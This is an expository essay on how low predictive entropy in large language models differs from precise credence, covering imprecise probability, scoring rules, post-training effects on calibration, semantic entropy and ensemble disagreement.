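# Low predictive entropy and precise credence in large models

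## Three things a confident answer might mean

A large language model is a neural network that, given some text, computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. When someone asks it a factual question, the probabilities often concentrate on a single answer. Researchers commonly interpret that concentration as confidence, or even as strength of belief. Philosophers of probability use a stricter notion. They define a credence as a degree of belief in a proposition, and they call an agent's credences precise when one probability function represents the agent's whole belief state. If only a set of probability functions can represent it, the credences are imprecise.

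A concentrated output and a precise credence are different things, though both are commonly called "sharp". *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin, 2026) gives the practical reason to distinguish them. A model can assign 99% to an answer because the evidence supports it, or because fine-tuning, a later round of training on a narrower set of examples, happened to favor it among several answers that the data leave open.

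### Entropy and the two sources of spread

The predictive distribution is the list of probabilities that a model assigns to the possible answers, or next tokens, for one input. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, the paper that accompanies a software package of that name, describe the standard set-up. Training picks out a function h that takes an input x to a distribution p(y | x, h) over outcomes y, and the hope is that this distribution comes close to the true conditional probability of y given x. Predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of the predictive distribution:

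H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers, and the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability. With two possible answers, it is highest for an even split, at 1 bit. A 90–10 split gives 0.47 bits, and a 99–1 split gives 0.08.

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability, and that spread can have two sources. Some of it may be outcome randomness, which would remain even for someone who knew the true probabilities, as with the toss of a fair coin. The rest is model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which predictor is right. Machine-learning papers call the first "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic". *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) distinguishes them by whether further information can reduce them. More training data can shrink the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part.

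A single distribution over outcomes has no separate entry for model uncertainty. Bayesian machine learning adds one by moving up a level, to a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probability distributions. The usual case is a posterior over models. Each model yields its own predictive distribution, the posterior gives each model a weight, and the weighted average is the prediction. The entropy of that average then splits in two, by a formula that appears in *Can we trust our models?* (2026):

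H(average prediction) = average of H(each model's prediction) + I(answer; model)

The last term is the mutual information between the answer and the model, or how much someone would learn about the answer by finding out which model is right. For example, an observer might know that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. The predictive distribution for each coin is 50–50, so its entropy is 1 bit. For the fair coin, the first term is 1 bit and the mutual information is zero. For the trick coin, each candidate model assigns probability 1 to one outcome, so the first term is zero and the mutual information is 1 bit.

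*What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?* (2026) points out that the need for the second level depends on the prediction target. If the target is itself a distribution, uncertainty about it has to be a distribution over distributions, or something similar, but if the target is one fixed quantity, an ordinary distribution, read as degrees of belief, is enough. Both cases occur in language modeling. Running text has many acceptable continuations, so the target there is a distribution. The question "Which element has atomic number 26?" has one answer, so any spread over answers, apart from differences in wording, is ignorance.

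### Precise does not mean extreme, or certain

In *Imprecise Probabilities*, Mahtani introduces precise credence with a pack of cards. Someone who knows only that the pack is normal and well shuffled should believe to degree 6/52 that the top card is a red picture card. On the classical Bayesian view, the agent has a number like this for every proposition they can entertain. These numbers form a probability function, meaning that none is negative, the certain event gets 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the sum of the two when A and B exclude each other. Mahtani contrasts the card example with whether it will snow in London on a New Year's Day years away. No exact figure comes to mind, and a range such as 0.1 to 0.4 seems more honest.

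The formal counterpart of that range is a credal set, the set of probability functions that represents an imprecise credence. Theorists usually take it to be closed and convex, meaning that it contains its boundary and every weighted mixture of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee whose members each have one complete set of opinions. Mahtani explains that whatever all the members agree on holds for the agent. If every function gives the snow a probability of at most 0.4, the agent's credence is at most 0.4. If the functions disagree about the exact value, there is no answer to what exactly the agent's credence is.

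The lower and upper probabilities of an event are the smallest and largest probabilities that members of the credal set give it. Each upper probability follows from a lower one, since the upper probability of rain, for example, is 1 minus the lower probability of no rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* also interprets these bounds as prices for a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise. The lower probability is the most the agent would pay for the ticket, and the upper probability is the least the agent would sell it for. For a precise agent, both are the same fair price. Different credal sets can share the same bounds, so the bounds only summarize the set.

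A credal set, unlike a second-order distribution, has no weights over its members. The difference is easy to miss because the same numbers can serve as either. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares the two by treating identical predictions both as a uniform distribution over predictors and as the basis for a credal set.

How precise a credence is doesn't depend on how close it is to 0 or 1. Someone who knows that a coin is fair has a credence of exactly 0.5 in heads. Every function in their credal set assigns heads a probability of 0.5, so the credence is fully precise even though the entropy is at its maximum. In another case, the functions in an agent's credal set might assign an answer probabilities ranging from 0.95 to 0.999. The entropy is below 0.3 bits under every function, but the agent has no single credence in the answer.

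A credence can also be precise when the agent is unsure of the underlying chances. Suppose a Bayesian has no idea how a coin is biased, so she puts a uniform prior on its chance of heads θ, from 0 to 1. Her probability for heads on the next toss is the average of θ under that prior, which is 1/2. Her second-order distribution fully represents her uncertainty about θ, but her credence is still precise because averaging over the prior gives a single probability for this event and for every other.

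Advocates of imprecise probability find this unsatisfactory. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, they would assign {0.5} to the fair coin and the whole interval [0, 1] to the unknown one, whereas the precise Bayesian assigns 0.5 to both. The Bayesian can reply that her conditional probabilities record the difference, which is known as resilience. After seeing one head, she moves from 1/2 to 2/3 on the unknown coin but stays at 1/2 on the fair one. The entry counters that these conditional probabilities still give her no reason to prefer a bet on the fair coin, a preference that many people have and that Ellsberg's urn made famous. The Bayesian's reply matters more for judging language models, because it shows that being unsure about the chances is no evidence of a credal set.

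### Eight trials and a thousand

The imprecise Dirichlet model from statistics quantifies the difference. Walley (1996) proposed it for predicting the next item in a series when the forecaster starts out knowing nothing. His standard example is a closed bag of coloured marbles.

Start with an ordinary Bayesian who is forecasting whether the next trial will succeed. Her prior has a centre t, which is her initial probability of success, and a strength s, which works like a number of earlier observations. After k successes in n trials her probability for the next success is

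(k + st) / (n + s)

a compromise between the observed frequency and t. A precise Bayesian has to choose one t. Walley's model fixes s and keeps every t between 0 and 1, so the result is a set of priors and, after the data, a set of posteriors. Letting t go to 0 gives the lower probability, k/(n + s), and letting it go to 1 gives the upper, (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2 the bounds are k/(n + 2) and (k + 2)/(n + 2). The lower one is what the frequency would be after two further failures, and the upper one what it would be after two further successes.

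The uniform prior is the member of this set with t = 1/2. It gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), the midpoint of the interval.

| Data | Lower probability | Upper probability | Width | Uniform prior | Entropy under the uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 successes in 8 trials | 0.800 | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.900 | 0.47 bits |
| 900 successes in 1,000 trials | 0.898 | 0.900 | 0.002 | 0.899 | 0.47 bits |

The single prior gives practically the same prediction in both rows, with the same entropy, but the interval is a hundred times wider in the first. Someone who saw only the predictive distribution could not tell whether it was based on eight trials or a thousand. In the first row, the entropy ranges across the credal set from 0 bits, at a probability of 1, to 0.72 bits, at a probability of 0.8. In the second row, it ranges only from 0.468 to 0.475 bits. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard, 2006)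 makes the same point with a record in which half the trials have succeeded. Each of the standard single priors then gives a probability of 1/2 that the next trial will succeed, whether there have been no trials or a thousand.

The widths in the table depend on the choice of s, the number of observations that halves the initial imprecision. Bernard lists 1 and 2 as the suggested values. With s = 1, the eight successes would give an interval of 0.89 to 1.00. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) argues that even with s = 2 the model learns too fast about categories with no observations. The eight-trial row has no failures, so a more cautious analyst would put its lower bound below 0.80. The contrast between the rows is similar for both suggested values, since the ratio of the widths is about 111 with s = 1 and 100 with s = 2.

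Walley's main reason for the model, though, was that the answer a single prior gives can depend on how the forecaster divides up the possibilities. Suppose six draws from the bag have produced one red marble. A uniform prior over "red" and "not red" gives 2/8 for red on the next draw, while a uniform prior over red, blue and green gives 2/9. The imprecise model gives a range of 1/8 to 3/8 under either division. Anyone who reads probabilities off a language model has the same problem, because the list of possible answers to an open-ended question has no natural end.

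### What it would take for a language model to have credences

So far the agent has been a person, or an idealised one. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, examine scientists' attributions of credences to language models. They argue that scientists mean these attributions literally, as descriptions of a supposed fact about the model rather than shorthand for token statistics. They think it is plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that even if such credences exist, the usual ways of measuring them may not track them, in which case most attributions could be false.

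We can try to estimate a model's credence by asking it for a number, by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, or by reading the output probabilities directly. The last method looks the most objective, but it requires a principle for converting probabilities of tokens into credences in propositions.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, supply one and hold that next-token probabilities fix how strongly a model believes something. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?", add up the probabilities of all the ways of assenting, as(p), and of all the ways of dissenting, ds(p), and define the credence as

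cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

If a model gives assent a probability of 0.72, dissent 0.08 and everything else 0.20, its credence is 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90. This definition assumes that the model has beliefs. Its proponents think a network that has only learned to continue text probably has none, because nothing makes truth the standard for its internal states. Fine-tuning for truthfulness, they say, can supply that standard.

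Keeling and Street consider the same ratio and reject it because it discards answers such as "probably" and "unsure", which also express an attitude to the proposition. If a model gives assent a probability of 0.09, dissent 0.01 and "I'm not sure" the remaining 0.90, the ratio again yields a credence of 0.90. Hofweber and colleagues leave hedges out on purpose. They treat a hedge as a comment on the model's own epistemic state, and they want to be able to ask whether that comment fits the credence. This is a reasonable aim, but the resulting measure returns one definite number even where the model is most likely to withhold judgement.

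Keeling and Street raise two further objections, both about stability. Rewording a question without changing its meaning can change the probabilities. Changing the temperature, a user-controlled setting that divides the network's raw scores before they become probabilities, can also change them, even though the weights stay the same. If a model splits two answers 90–10 at the usual training temperature of 1, the split becomes 99–1 at 0.5, and the entropy falls from 0.47 bits to about 0.10. At 2, the split is 75–25 and the entropy is 0.81 bits. Keeling and Street allow that the training temperature is a non-arbitrary choice, which answers the objection about temperature but not the one about wording.

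Even if the ratio is right, it gives a number for each proposition, and nothing in its definition makes those numbers coherent. A model could have cr(p) = 0.9 and cr(not-p) = 0.3. Hofweber and colleagues accept this and treat coherence as a norm that a model fine-tuned for truthfulness ought to meet but may well violate. To have precise credences, a model needs a whole probability function, and getting 0.9 from one prompt does not establish that it has one. Hofweber and colleagues also warn that believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France is different from believing that there is a 99% chance that it is.

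### Three hypotheses and a working definition

Measurements of a model's confidence usually vary. The same model might put 0.85 on an answer in one test and 0.95 in another. This variation alone doesn't show that the model's credence lacks an exact value. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, the philosopher Isaac Levi called a belief "imprecise" if it has an exact strength that introspection or questioning fails to pin down, and "indeterminate" if it would have no exact strength even under perfect measurement. A credal set, as defined above, represents an indeterminate belief. If a belief is only imprecise, some single function in the range accounts for everything the agent rationally chooses, whereas there may be no such function if the belief is indeterminate.

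A confident answer from a language model is compatible with three hypotheses. The model may have one probability function, with the scatter in its answers being noise around it. It may have a credal set, with the confident answer coming from one member or a mixture of members, while the other members would have given different answers. Or it may have no stable belief state, because its answers depend so heavily on wording, task and random sampling that neither a function nor a set fitted to some of them would predict the rest.

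The last of these may be true of some models, but it describes others poorly. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision. They then inferred one number per case from some of the responses and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked held-out responses correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons for the most capable models, where guessing would score 50%, and did much worse for weak models.

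This counts against the hypothesis that there is no stable state, at least for capable models in these settings. It does less to distinguish a single probability function from a set of them, because an agent with a credal set who always acted on the lower probability would also be predictable from one number. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second hidden number per case and found no detectable gain, but they did not design that extension to represent lower and upper probabilities.

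They also found that we need to specify what holds the belief, because two conversations with the same weights can amount to two somewhat different believers. When they let a model reason several times about the same case and then asked for a probability, about half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow.

As a working definition, a system is an effectively sharp believer if its predictions, updates and choices over a stated range fit one probability function within a stated tolerance, and if that function fits them better than a credal set or the hypothesis that the system has no stable belief state. This behavioural definition leaves open whether the system has mental states in the sense that concerns Keeling and Street. The range has to specify the subject matter, the kinds of prompt and the bearer of the beliefs, whether that is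 the weights or a single conversation. Because a single function is a credal set with one member, allowing larger sets can never worsen the fit to the same data. The comparison therefore has to account for the credal set's extra flexibility, for instance by scoring both on responses not used in the fitting.

An agent who followed Walley's model would never have a strictly precise credence about the next trial, however many trials it had seen, so its credence could only be "effectively" precise, within some tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, the agent with 900 successes in 1,000 trials would count as having a precise credence, but the agent with eight successes in eight would not, even though the midpoints of their intervals differ by less than 0.001.

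## What one output distribution leaves undetermined

An ideal forecaster can arrive at a probability of 0.90 after eight trials or after a thousand, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the number alone. Training a language model doesn't resolve this ambiguity, because the training loss determines only what probability the model should output, and many different states of uncertainty can produce that probability.

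### One label at a time

During pre-training, a network incurs a log loss of −log₂ p at each step, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a certain context occurs many times, and token A follows it in 90% of cases and token B in the rest. If the model always gives A a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.9 log₂ q − 0.1 log₂ (1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.9. Statisticians call a loss with this property a strictly proper scoring rule: a forecaster minimises the expected loss by giving the true probabilities, and in no other way.

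The loss is lowest when the learner gives A a probability of 0.9, but very different second-order distributions could produce that output. The learner could put all its weight on a predictor that gives A 0.9, split its weight evenly between predictors that give A 0.8 and 1.0, or put 90% of its weight on a predictor that gives A 1.0 and 10% on one that gives B 1.0. In each case the average is 0.9 and its entropy is 0.47 bits, but the mutual information between the answer and the predictor is 0, 0.11 and 0.47 bits respectively. Credal sets are even less constrained, because they have no weights that must average to 0.9. The intervals from 0.899 to 0.901, from 0.8 to 1.0 and from 0 to 1 all contain 0.9.

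More text alone does not settle what a single output distribution leaves undetermined, because even if the same context recurs a million times, the total loss depends only on how often each token followed it. If a learner were instead scored jointly on two outcomes from the same unknown source, the loss could differ between predictors that agree on each outcome separately but disagree about the pair.

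### No loss rewards a faithful second-order report

An obvious remedy is to train the network to output a second-order distribution Q. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) examined the losses proposed for this. The simplest scores Q by the average loss of the predictions in it. Suppose a coin has landed heads eight times in ten. If Q puts all its weight on a 0.8 chance of heads, the loss is 0.72 bits per toss. If Q divides its weight evenly between 0.7 and 0.9, the mean is the same but the loss is 0.77 bits, because log loss is convex. Minimizing this loss therefore trains the network to express no uncertainty about the chance of heads, and the figures would be the same for 800 heads in 1,000 tosses.

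Researchers therefore add a penalty that grows as Q moves away from a uniform distribution. The reported uncertainty then depends on λ, the penalty's weight. In a simulation with a fair coin, Bengs and colleagues measured the entropy of the best Q, which could range from 0 for a single point to about 9.97 for a uniform distribution. After ten tosses, the entropy was 0 with λ = 0.00001, 7.38 with λ = 0.1 and 9.96 with λ = 10. With λ = 10, it was still 4.87 after 100,000 tosses, when there was almost nothing left to learn about the coin.

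A cleverer loss might do better, and Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) asked whether one could exist. Their learner believes Q, reports some Q̂, and incurs a loss L(Q̂, y) when the outcome y occurs. To find the expected loss, the learner averages over the probabilities p that Q allows, and then over the outcomes that each p allows:

S(Q̂, Q) = E[Σ p(y) L(Q̂, y)] = Σ p̄(y) L(Q̂, y)

Here p̄ is the average prediction under Q. The second step holds because the sum is linear in p, so the learner's belief affects the expected loss only through p̄.

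No loss of this form can be strictly proper for second-order reports. One learner might be sure that the chance of A is 0.9, while another divides her weight evenly between 0.8 and 1.0. Any given report has the same expected loss for both. If the first learner's honest report uniquely minimized her expected loss, it would also uniquely minimize the second learner's, so the second would have to misreport her belief to do best.

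The argument assumes that each report is scored against a single outcome and that the loss depends only on those two things. It assumes nothing about the network's architecture or the amount of data. The published theorem goes further and rules out even weakly proper losses, under which an honest report need only tie for best, if the loss meets either of two conditions. Bengs and colleagues note that these conditions do not cover every loss. The stronger claim also seems to be wrong. With two possible answers, the Brier score (squared error) of the average prediction meets one of the conditions, and an honest report does tie for best under it. But every other report with the same average ties too, so the learner still gains nothing from honesty.

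Bengs and colleagues attribute the problem to a missing level of data. Estimating Q from frequencies would require a sample of true probabilities, but each input has only one true distribution, and nobody observes it. They conclude that learning at this level has to be Bayesian and start from a prior, which affects how much uncertainty the learner reports.

This result is about incentives, so a network might still learn to represent its model uncertainty for another reason, for example because doing so helps it predict long documents. But a good score on single answers is no evidence that it has.

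### Sharper outputs without new evidence

Entropy can also change without new evidence, most simply when the temperature changes. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T, and the results are then rescaled to sum to 1. Halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling. A split of 0.80 against 0.20 becomes 0.64 against 0.04, or about 0.94 against 0.06 after rescaling, and the entropy drops from 0.72 to 0.32 bits. The odds rise from 4:1 to 16:1. To justify that change, a Bayesian would need an observation four times as likely under the first answer as under the second.

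Training can have much the same effect as a temperature setting, but a user can see and undo the setting, whereas a change inside the weights is harder to notice. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, answer 3,000 trivia questions. They fine-tuned it on its own answers, whether right or wrong, and repeated the cycle for five rounds. By the last set of generated answers, the model's entropy per token had fallen by 60%, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats (0.42 to 0.17 bits). Accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%.

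The model's confidence scores did not become better at separating right answers from wrong ones either. The usual measure of this, AUROC, went from 0.711 to 0.704. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Accuracy on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident fell from 87% to 80%. Applying a single temperature in each round, chosen without using the correct answers, undid most of the shift in overall confidence.

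How sharp the model became depended on details of the training procedure that have no bearing on any trivia question. Sumit and colleagues point out that if a model trains once on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change is zero. Their standard procedure instead trained on each answer twice and cut off the least likely tokens when sampling. When they removed both of these differences, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last, though they ran this version only once.

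Training that concentrates a model's probability can improve its answers. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes training that rewards only low entropy, without supplying correct answers, and reports better scores on several mathematics and science benchmarks. Some of that improvement came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that training on a single unlabelled example produced gains comparable to those of reinforcement learning, and attributes them to restructuring what the model already knew. Entropy fell in both studies, but the experimenters had to check the answers to learn whether accuracy had improved.

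### What post-training does to the probabilities

Most people use models that have been through post-training, which turns a pretrained "base" model into an assistant. It usually includes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that maximising expected reward can leave most of a model's probability on a single output.

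Suppose the evidence available to a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being right and answer B a 40% chance, and the model is trained with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives A with probability q, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the entropy to zero, although the evidence is still 60–40. Training on log loss would have kept q at 0.6, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. The output probabilities of the reward-trained model describe a policy for choosing answers, and there is no reason to expect them to also forecast which answer is right.

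Developers usually limit the drift by penalising distance from the base model. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training under such a constraint as redistributing probability within the pretrained distribution. The penalty's weight, β, then controls the sharpness. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its base probability times exp(expected reward / β). Starting from 60–40 in the example, A's probability rises to about 0.92 when β is 0.1 and 0.99 when β is 0.05.

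The largest comparison of base and post-trained models here is *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 650 evaluations on mathematics and trivia questions, with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size, but many post-trained models were overconfident.

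They also compared three models with a common origin, which helps to isolate the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, both trained with log loss, were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers with a loss that is not proper, was much worse calibrated. Reasoning before answering also worsened calibration, but not always in the same direction. Base models that reasoned through school mathematics problems became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right but appeared in well under 100% of the samples.

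Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers makes models too confident in wrong answers. They argue that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, and they improved calibration at similar accuracy by separating the two objectives. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) gives conditions under which a reward that depends on confidence encourages both accuracy and calibration. Interpreting a post-trained model's probabilities therefore requires knowing the reward, which developers do not always publish.

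The final distribution looks the same whether reinforcement learning adds ability or only concentrates probability on answers the base model could already give. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites research on both sides of this question. If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability, a drop in entropy after post-training is close to a change of temperature, but if it adds ability, part of the drop may reflect better answers.

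Sharpness can change even when the weights are fixed. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight answers per problem from two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a written chain of reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On one mathematics benchmark, the probability rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models right more often, but someone counting matching answers would have taken the greater agreement among their wrong answers for confidence.

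### Calibrated and ignorant

Testing calibration is not enough to solve the problem. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that its 90% predictions come true 90% of the time. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the counterexample of a predictor that ignores the context and always outputs the overall frequency of each token. If "the" makes up 5% of all tokens, the predictor gives it a probability of 5% everywhere, and "the" appears 5% of the time, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated.

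For a calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the mean predictive entropy into two parts:

mean H(q) = H(Y | X) + I(Y; X | q)

The uncertainty about the next token that remains once the model's prediction is known has two parts. One is outcome randomness, which is irreducible. The other is reducible and comes from information in the context that the model failed to use.

The table applies this to a predictor that gives A a probability of 0.90 in every context. It is calibrated in all three cases, because A follows 90% of the time overall.

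| What actually follows | Mean predictive entropy | Irreducible part | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with probability 0.90 in every context | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 bits |
| A with probability 0.99 in half of the contexts and 0.81 in the others | 0.47 bits | 0.39 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Always A in 90% of the contexts, always B in the others | 0.47 bits | 0 bits | 0.47 bits |

The predictor's outputs are the same in the first case, where it has done as well as anyone could, as in the last, where it has missed everything there was to learn.

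The split does support one inference from low entropy. Neither part can be negative, so a calibrated model with a mean entropy of 0.08 bits is missing at most 0.08 bits per prediction on average. Pretrained models are close to calibrated. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues recalibrated 45 pretrained checkpoints, the log loss improved by less than 0.34%. Many post-trained models are poorly calibrated, so their loss includes an additional calibration error and this limit no longer applies.

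But the ceiling applies to an average over contexts, so the model may still be badly wrong in rare ones. It also limits the gap between the predictions and the truth, and whether a credence is precise does not depend on the truth. Suppose an agent's credal set for each of a thousand questions runs from 0.95 to 0.999, and the agent always announces 0.99. If 990 of the answers are right, the announcements are perfectly calibrated, even though the agent has no precise credence in any of the answers.

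The boundary between the two parts is not fixed either. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, point out that a coin toss counts as random until someone measures the coin's full physical state, after which the outcome is a matter of knowledge. In the formula above, the boundary depends on what X includes. A question that can't be answered from the prompt alone may be easy to answer with a search engine.

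### Confidence in a token and confidence in an answer

Real answers are longer than a single token, and entropy over tokens can then mislead in both directions. A model might respond to a question about the capital of France with "Paris" half the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 20% of the time. The entropy over these strings is 1.49 bits, although the model always gives the same city. Conversely, if a model begins its answer with "The" 99% of the time, the first token has very low entropy, even if the model then names either of two cities with equal probability.

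Semantic entropy deals with this by measuring spread over meanings. As Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, describe it, the procedure is to sample several responses, group those that mean the same thing, add up the probabilities within each group, and compute

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

over the groups C. A second language model typically does the grouping, putting two responses together if each entails the other. In the first example all the responses fall into one group, so the semantic entropy is zero.

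Semantic entropy is zero when every response gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong. Ma and colleagues report that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. They tested semantic entropy as an error detector with two models on Chinese and English trivia, and its AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.77 overall. On questions with unanimous responses, the AUROC was exactly 0.50 because every such question gets the same score.

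Part of the blind spot comes from using few samples. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.55, five samples will all agree on it about 5% of the time, so five matching responses cannot rule out a fairly even split. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) were stricter, counting an error as self-consistent only if all 15 samples repeated it. By the same 5% threshold, this suggests a probability of at least about 0.82. But they sampled at temperature 0.5, and for two answers that differ in one token, 0.82 at that temperature corresponds to only 0.68 at temperature 1.

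Drawing more samples would not reveal every error, since a model can give a wrong answer with a probability of 0.999. Tan and colleagues compared models of increasing size on science questions. In the larger models, errors that varied between samples were much rarer, while self-consistent errors, which repeat across samples, were about as common or slightly more so. For Llama 3.1 8B on these questions, semantic entropy distinguished right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but its AUROC for self-consistent errors was 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The low figure follows almost directly from the definition, because self-consistent errors have no spread and some right answers do.

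### What it means that entropy predicts errors

Engineers can reasonably reply that entropy works for detecting errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) surveys many methods that flag an answer when an uncertainty score passes a threshold. The AUROC of 0.88 for varying errors is a strong result. Entropy is also associated with errors outside question answering. *Lost in Stories* (2026) examined long stories by two Qwen models and found an average entropy of 1.28 in passages that contradicted the rest of the story, against 1.14 and 1.07 for the stories as a whole.

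Uncertainty measures do not always reliably predict whether an answer is correct. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy, because models repeat the misconceptions confidently. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) notes that measures of total uncertainty degrade when the question itself is unclear. The relationship between probability and correctness can also reverse. In Althoubi's experiment with the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on.

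Where entropy does predict errors, the output probabilities carry information about how reliable the model is on different questions. This would be surprising if the probabilities were mere artefacts of wording, so it counts somewhat against the hypothesis that the model has no stable belief state.

AUROC gives little evidence about whether the model's state is a single probability function, because it depends only on how the answers rank. If every question has two possible answers, squaring the odds on all of them changes the entropies but not their ranking, so the AUROC stays the same. Squaring the odds turns a precise credence of 0.80 into one of 0.94, which is a different belief, but an error detector would perform equally well with the original or the squared odds.

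A single output distribution also cannot distinguish a precise believer from an imprecise one. Suppose one forecaster has a uniform prior over each unknown chance and announces the resulting probability. Another uses Walley's set of priors with s = 2 and announces the midpoint of the resulting interval, which always equals the first forecaster's probability. Any test of entropy, calibration or error detection that uses only these announcements must give both forecasters the same score, though only the first has precise credences.

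Other models can supply some of the information missing from a single model's outputs. Tan and colleagues examined the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them.

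## Comparing independently trained models

If two models learn from the same text and each is confident in a different answer, something besides the text, such as their random initial weights, must have helped determine those answers. A practical test is to train or collect several models that the same data could have produced and check whether they agree where each is confident. Training normally leaves one set of weights, and such a group, called an ensemble, gives a small sample of the others that could have resulted.

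### Setting up the comparison

The experimenter first has to decide how the members of an ensemble will differ. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues assembled 72 ensembles of public models, the largest with 671 billion parameters (trained numbers) per member. In 28 of them, the members differ only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and usually the order of the training data. Another 27 involve reruns or small changes to the training recipe or the text. The other 17 combine models that differ more, such as models of similar size from two generations of the Qwen series. They also trained their own family of small character-level models, which predict text one byte at a time.

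Comparing models that differ only in their random seed shows which predictions the training recipe and data set don't determine, but it can't reveal errors that the recipe causes in every run. Changing the recipe or architecture can reveal some of those errors, though some of the resulting disagreement may arise only because one model is weaker or was trained on different text.

Models from different families usually divide text into different tokens, so their next-token probabilities are not directly comparable. In an example from *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the small model OLMo2-1B gives the continuation "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005 after the text "Hello wor". The probability is low because the model's training text never split "world" at that point, not because the model is uncertain about the word. A model with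 another vocabulary might give "ld" a high probability, and the two would seem to disagree. The paper's proposed method adds up the probabilities of all valid token sequences that match the text so far, which gives each model a distribution over the next byte.

*Lossless Vocabulary Reduction for Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler option, which is to combine the vocabularies and give each model a probability of zero for any token it lacks. Those zeros can be mistaken for confident predictions, so this option is better for pooling the models' predictions than for measuring disagreement. For factual questions, experimenters can instead group whole answers by meaning and compare their probabilities.

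All the models have to score the same inputs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used 96 passages of web text collected in August 2026 to avoid passages the models had memorized, since memorization alone would make them agree. They restricted most comparisons to models whose vocabularies could be aligned token by token, and reported results per byte.

### Three members and one answer

Suppose three models answer a question with two possible answers, A and B, and give A probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.60.

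| | Probability of A | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| First member | 0.99 | 0.081 bits |
| Second member | 0.97 | 0.194 bits |
| Third member | 0.60 | 0.971 bits |
| Mean of the three entropies | | 0.415 bits |
| Averaged prediction | 0.853 | 0.601 bits |

The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. For a finite ensemble, it is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the mean entropy of the members:

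0.601 − 0.415 = 0.186 bits

If all three members had given A a probability of 0.853, the averaged prediction and its entropy would have been the same, but the disagreement would have been zero.

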